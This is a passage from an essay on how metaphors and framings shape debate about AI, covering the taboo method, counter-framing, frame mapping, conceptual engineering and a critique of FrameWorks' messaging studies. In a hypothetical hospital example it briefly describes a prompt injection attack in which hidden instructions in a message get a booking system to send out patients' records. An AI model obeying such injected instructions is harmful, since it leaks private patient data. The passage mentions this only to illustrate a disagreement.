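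The literature does contain alternatives. Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI, and Bender rejects the term. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes Johnson and Verdicchio's proposal to treat an AI system as a combination of computers and the people around them, so that nobody mistakes a machine's autonomy for that of the humans who direct it. It also cites a study by Fast and Horvitz, who traced hopes and fears about AI through 30 years of the New York Times. A similar search for alternatives to "intelligence" could show whether they ever reach ordinary readers.

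As for the remaining sign, nobody seems to have tested whether people recognise the influence of the word "intelligence" on their own views. But the Parliament's note is evidence against claim 6, at least for policy specialists, because it shows that they can notice a frame while it is dominant. The Parliament helped to write the AI Act, and it had already named the metaphor and asked for others. Sinha likewise calls the comparison with human thought "inescapable" in an article that rejects it.

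Some people would also deny that "intelligence" is still a metaphor for AI. A word can become literal because its meaning has stretched, as "blockbuster" did, and people may then have lost sight of a comparison, as claim 6 suggests. A word can also become literal because the thing it describes has changed. If AI systems now have abilities that people would ordinarily call intelligence, those who use the word literally may be describing them correctly.

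### How quickly AI metaphors change

Nerlich found that metaphors for chatbots changed quickly, which suggests that the vocabulary of AI had not locked people into one view. In August 2024, she listed current metaphors with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, including the crystal ball, the oracle, the digital assistant and the Swiss army knife. A second list, also made with Claude about a year later, included the funhouse mirror, snake oil and "theft-tech". Nerlich concluded that the discussion had moved from hype to critique, and suggested a few months later that it might be swinging towards a better-informed optimism.

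The two lists are not directly comparable, however, because the first came from public discussion, including marketing, and the second from academic papers. Companies tend to praise their products and scholars tend to criticise them, so the lists could differ in this way even if nobody had changed their metaphors. Nerlich says that the people making the metaphors had changed and the boundaries between the lists are fuzzy. Some of the criticism was also older, since "stochastic parrot", a name for systems that string words together without understanding them, dates from 2021.

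*From tools to thieves* gives better evidence of change, because the researchers kept asking the same question. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about 1,000 Americans a month, with some gaps, to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They used a language model to score the 11,790 valid answers for human-likeness and warmth. To score "AI is a teacher" for human-likeness, for example, they compared the model's probabilities for "He is a teacher" and "It is a teacher". Over the period, human-likeness scores rose by 34 per cent and warmth scores by 41 per cent.

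The public's metaphors became friendlier in the months before Nerlich saw criticism take over. Both findings may be right, since they cover different people and mostly different periods. Neither fits the idea that everyone is stuck with a single picture of AI. But a new metaphor is easy to try, whereas a new name or legal definition means rewriting documents, and a new measure makes old results hard to compare with new ones. A frame could therefore persist in institutions even as the way people talk about AI keeps changing.

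Companies change their metaphors too. *Comparing Design Metaphors and User-Driven Metaphors for Interaction Design* (2026) notes that Twitter came to describe itself as a "real-time information network" as it grew, and that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a "step" towards more powerful systems. It also proposes tracking companies' and users' metaphors over time to see which change first. Companies may have considerable influence over which frames become dominant if they usually lead, but they may mostly be repeating what their customers already say if users lead.

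## Methods for noticing and changing a frame

Agre gradually freed himself from his field's assumptions by keeping a notebook for a couple of years. Quicker methods exist, but researchers have tested few of them properly.

### Banning the disputed word

One method is for both sides in an argument to stop using the disputed word and its synonyms and describe what they mean instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, explains it in "Taboo Your Words", an essay on the site Read the Sequences. In the party game Taboo, a player has to get a partner to guess a word such as "baseball" without using words like "sport", "bat" or "pitch". Suppose Albert says that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. Without the word "sound", Albert says that the air vibrates and Barry says that nobody hears anything, and these two claims don't contradict each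 other.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, describes a similar procedure, the "method of elimination":

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the two sides still disagree about, and that would settle at least part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that. If there isn't, the dispute was probably only about the word.

Suppose a hospital is about to let an AI system rebook appointments. One manager, Priya, argues that the system is safe, and another, Daniel, argues that it isn't. They agree not to use the words "safe", "dangerous", "secure" and "risk".

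Priya says that the system made 20 mistakes in 10,000 trial bookings, compared with about 60 when staff do the work. Daniel says that a stranger could use a prompt injection attack, hiding instructions in a message to get the system to send out patients' records. Each accepts the other's claim, but they had been using "safe" to mean two different things.

But Priya still wants to switch the system on and Daniel still doesn't, so they look for a sentence they disagree about and find "A stranger will get hold of records this way within a year." Priya puts the chance at 1 per cent because she thinks the system can only text numbers already in a patient's file. Daniel puts it at 20 per cent because he thinks it can text any number. An engineer can find out who is right about this by looking at the settings. If they then agree on the chance but not on what to do, they must disagree about how many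 wrong bookings they would accept to prevent one leak, which is a question about values.

Banning a word doesn't always help. If the supplier's contract promises a "safe" system, a court may have to decide what the word means. Chalmers gives "torture" as another case where the word itself matters, because people judge an act differently once they count it as torture. Some words may also be so basic that people have no other way to say what they disagree about. If "good" were a language's only moral term, banning it would leave speakers unable to express the moral disagreements they still had.

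Yudkowsky says the method works far better than defining terms, but nobody seems to have tested this in an experiment. The problem at least is real, since people in Second Raven's interviews had pictured different things when they answered the same question about AI. The method can also expose false agreement. Yudkowsky guesses that futurists who all expect "Artificial Intelligence" within 30 years would disagree if they had to describe what they expected to see.

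However, somebody has to suspect a word before anyone can ban it. Priya and Daniel both assume that the hospital should automate its bookings, and banning "safe" won't make them question that.

### Reversing the wording

If a company says that its filter blocks 98 per cent of requests for help with weapons, a reader can restate this as "the filter lets 2 per cent through". Turning percentages into counts also helps. If people make 50,000 such requests a year, 1,000 get past the filter. Restating the claim should weaken equivalence framing, because each wording supplies the reference point that the other leaves out.

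James Druckman tested this in an experiment published in 2004. Several hundred people answered a set of problems, including the disease problem, worded either positively or negatively. Some read only one version. Others read one version and then a counter-frame, which restated the same problem in the opposite wording. A third set discussed the problem in small groups before answering. In some groups everyone had read the same wording, while other groups were mixed.

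The usual framing effects appeared among people who had read one wording and answered alone. They mostly disappeared among people who had also read the opposite wording or had talked with people who had read it. Discussion among people who had read the same wording reduced the effects less. A committee whose members have all read the same briefing may therefore be little better protected from framing than one person reading alone, so its chair could give half the members the opposite wording.

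These results show only that the first wording no longer determined people's choices, not that they chose better. DeKay's later experiment also suggests that giving both numbers may not remove the effect entirely.

Emphasis framing is harder to reverse, because a statement like "nobody can remove these bacteria from the soil" has no positive equivalent. To counter it, a reader needs another fact, such as how much money the bacteria save. Rival frames that rely on different facts can also differ in how persuasive they are, so hearing both doesn't guarantee a balanced view.

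### Using several metaphors

A metaphor hides features of a technology that its source lacks, but a second metaphor with a different source may reveal them. The method is to write down what each metaphor suggests, and then where it does not fit the technology. A conclusion that depends on only one of the metaphors needs support from facts about the technology.

*Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) lists the benefits as well as the dangers of using "war" and "race" as metaphors in AI policy. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026), a guide from an American think tank that advises campaigners on wording, recommends saying that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" society's biases, but warns that "echo" can mislead in one way. The table lists further ways that metaphors can mislead.

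| Metaphor | What it brings out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI development is a race | Effort, clear goals, and rules that all competitors follow | It hides what happens after somebody wins |
| AI policy is a war | Urgency and the need to act together | It turns people who disagree into enemies |
| AI echoes bias | The bias was in the data first | Listeners may blame individual programmers, and a real echo fades |
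| AI amplifies bias | One system can affect millions of people | An amplifier makes everything louder, but an AI system may strengthen some patterns and lose others |

There is little direct evidence that this exercise improves reasoning. In the crime experiments, a metaphor at the end of the text made no detectable difference, so a second metaphor may come too late to correct the first. Comparing metaphors is probably better done before reading a report than afterwards.

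### Mapping the frames in a set of texts

The methods so far deal with one argument at a time. Researchers count metaphors to find out which ones dominate a whole debate, but they often invent their own categories. One researcher may label a metaphor "conflict" while another labels it "battle", which makes their results hard to compare.

Stone built a standard list of metaphor frames. Stone started with MetaNet, a database of 685 metaphors that grew out of Lakoff and Johnson's work, grouped them by source, so that "battlefield" and "invading a territory" both went under War, and checked the groups against 82 studies of political language. The list has 22 main frames and 27 narrower ones, such as Race within Journey. To use it, an analyst marks the figurative phrases in a set of texts, assigns each to a frame and counts them.

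Because the list is fixed in advance, researchers can also use it to check which frames are missing from a body of texts.

An earlier project, Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, analysed 300,000 words about AI from politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. The four dominant frames were Race, Journey, War and Building. Frames are evidently hard to avoid, because the project's own subtitle uses the War frame in describing advocates of safer AI as "losing the framing war".

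The counts depend on judgement. Stone gives the example of a nation's future as "the path of a boat", which could belong under Journey or under transport, and chose Journey. Nobody has yet checked whether other people would sort the metaphors in the same way. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

*kappa* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

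If two people agree on 80 of 100 phrases and would have agreed on 40 by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.67. A kappa near zero would mean that the map reflects the analyst's judgment more than the texts.

Faded metaphors are another difficulty. Stone's examples of War include "Deploying AI Safety", but programmers talk about deploying software without thinking of soldiers. Counting such phrases may overstate how warlike a debate is.

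A fixed list can also miss frames specific to one technology. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) instead sets four broad categories, such as how new the technology seems and how people evaluate it, and lets researchers find the frames within each. Researchers using the model on British news found that journalists presented both big data and generative AI as revolutionary, but only generative AI as human-like.

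### Changing what a word means

People who notice a frame may want to change the words that express it. Philosophers call the deliberate improvement of concepts conceptual engineering. Isaac and Koch describe how Chalmers divides this work into the stages of designing a concept, getting people to use it and evaluating it.

People improve concepts for different purposes. As Thomasson explains, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted to replace vague concepts with exact ones that scientists could use to state general laws. Sally Haslanger wanted to fight injustice. She proposed, roughly, that to be a woman is to be someone whom society subordinates because of bodily features that people take as signs of a female role in reproduction. She meant the definition to expose the subordination, not to describe how people ordinarily use the word.

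Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply the method to AI in *What Is AI Safety?*. Many researchers describe AI safety as preventing catastrophes from future systems, or as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the term should cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so that people judge each project on its merits. Under that definition, work on the hospital's wrong bookings and on its leaked records would both be AI safety. The hospital couldn't use the definition to decide how much harm is acceptable.

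One objection is that people who revise a word's meaning "simply change the topic", as Herman Cappelen puts it (quoted in McPherson and Plunkett 2024). P. F. Strawson raised this objection against Carnap, and Cappelen, whose book *Fixing Language* (2018) is one of the field's main works, named it "Strawson's Challenge". If the hospital asks whether the system is safe, and the supplier says yes because it defines "safe" as "passed our tests", the supplier has answered a different question. Haslanger's definition faces a similar complaint, since it implies that a female head of state whom nobody subordinates is not a woman.

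Cappelen replies that a topic is broader than a word's exact meaning. When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, Pluto stopped counting as one, but people discussing planets before and after the change were discussing the same topic. In *The role of concepts in fixing language*, Sawyer agrees that a topic can stay the same through such changes but argues that Cappelen can't explain how without referring to concepts, which he leaves out of his theory.

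Another reply is that changing the subject can be an improvement if the new question better serves the purpose of the old one. This distinguishes Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal from the supplier's trick. Someone who asks what AI safety research has achieved probably wants to know whether it prevents harm, and the wider definition serves that purpose. The hospital wants to know what will happen to its patients, and a definition based on the supplier's tests may not help it find out.

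The other main objection is that nobody controls how people use words. de Donato-Rodríguez (2025) includes this "implementation challenge" in an overview of the field. The philosopher Max Deutsch argues that announcing what you will mean by a word in your own paper is too easy to need a theory. He thinks changing what the word means for everyone would matter, but that nobody knows how to do it. Cappelen largely accepts that nobody knows how, but thinks people should keep trying.

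The dilemma leaves out intermediate cases. Astronomers could redefine "planet" for textbooks because they have an organisation whose rulings other people follow. A legislature can define "AI" for one law. "Prompt injection" caught on without official backing, perhaps because it had few established rivals. Federal agencies still write "AI" despite President Trump's renaming order. Someone who wants to change a word therefore has a better chance with a small group that needs the new meaning than with the whole public.

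### What FrameWorks tested

Campaigners can also look for wordings that shift opinion without trying to change what words mean. The FrameWorks Institute's research on AI included 8,255 people across the United States. Of these, 7,867 adults took part in three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. The rest took part in interviews, discussion groups and a pilot survey of 250 people.

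The pilot compared five definitions of AI. All five described it as finding patterns in large amounts of data, and one added that it "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". People did better on a quiz about AI after reading a definition, and 21 per cent said that their understanding had changed. But no comparison group took the quiz twice without reading a definition, so it is unclear whether repeating the quiz alone would have had a similar effect.

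The main experiments tested 32 short messages, including definitions, metaphors, appeals to fairness, rights or justice, and criticism of corporations. In each experiment, a control group read no message. The table lists the published effects.

| Message | Statement that people rated | Change compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data produce biased results (two versions) | AI is unbiased | −3.2% and −3.0% |
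| The same two versions | Biased AI, or biased generative AI, causes harm | +2.8% to +7.2% |
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
| AI "echoes" society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% |
| AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
| AI "amplifies" society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
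| AI "amplifies" society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% |

FrameWorks doesn't publish the averages or the spread behind these percentages, so they can't be converted exactly into Cohen's *d*. With about 225 people in each group, a difference would need a *d* of roughly 0.18 to be statistically significant. Several effects in the table were not significant, including the smaller "echo" effect and the last one listed.

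Chance may also have produced some of the significant results. If each of the 32 messages was compared with the control group on five outcomes, there were 160 comparisons, and about eight would be significant even if no message had any effect. FrameWorks describes no correction for this and publishes only the numbers that support its recommendations.

The experiments are also weak evidence about metaphors. No group read the same claims in plain words, so the results don't separate the effect of "echo" from the effect of the surrounding information. The version about powerful people did better than the other "echo" message, but it also made an extra claim.

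All the published effects are on beliefs about AI. The surveys also measured support for policies, such as letting people sue companies whose AI harms them, but the published results include no increase in that support. Brugman and colleagues similarly found that metaphorical words affected beliefs more than attitudes. Most of the fieldwork took place before chatbots became part of everyday life, so the same messages might work differently now.

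### Helping people reason and winning them over

The FrameWorks Institute states openly that its toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), is for advocates, organisers, communicators and policy leaders. In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, the institute's chief executive, Kendall-Taylor (2026), calls for messages that "increase demand for regulating this technology". Kendall-Taylor criticises a senator for comparing the Senate to a glacier and AI's risks to a rushing stream, arguing that talk of an unstoppable technology makes people give up on controlling it. This criticism concerns the metaphor's effect, not whether the Senate is too slow.

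Persuasion of this kind can still teach people something. People choose AI's training data, and learning this helps someone understand the technology. It becomes a problem when a communicator chooses a wording for the conclusion it produces. FrameWorks recommends saying that AI isn't conscious partly because this pushes "existential fears" into the background. But a system can be dangerous without being conscious, so the statement may calm people without giving them a good reason to be calm. The surveys also counted the belief that AI can develop consciousness as a misconception, although experts disagree about it, so "better understanding" in this research partly means agreeing with FrameWorks.

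Testing a message on an audience also won't show whether it is accurate. In one of the recommended examples, insurers' AI rates patients who spend little on health care as high risk and denies them treatment, which excludes many Black patients from extra care. In the best-known case of this kind, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented in 2019, the algorithm offered extra help to patients it rated as high risk, but it rated many Black patients too low because the health system had spent less on them. The example has the mechanism backwards, but Black patients miss out on care in both versions, so a focus group could respond well to either.

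*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) recommends mobilising the public around everyday concerns, such as jobs, relationships and mental health, to create "policy demand" for measures against AI's risks. It also identifies two especially receptive groups, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians". Concerns about jobs may be sound, but if campaigners care most about catastrophe and talk about jobs because that wins more support, their audience never gets to examine their main reason.

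People can also use the other methods to win an argument, for example by restating only an opponent's statistics in the opposite wording, or by banning "safe" but keeping "reckless". Stone recommends frame mapping both to journalists who want to analyze a speaker's metaphors and to advocates who want to compare their position with their opponents'. The procedure is the same for both, but journalists should apply it to every side.

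A method helps people reason if its user applies it to their own side and accepts unwelcome results. It becomes a way to persuade people if the user keeps only the results that support a conclusion already chosen. Outsiders can look for signs of this by checking whether the user published the wordings that moved opinion the other way, and whether the message would still work if the audience knew why it was chosen. Priya and Daniel's exercise clearly helps people reason, because either of them could have turned out to be wrong about the phone numbers.
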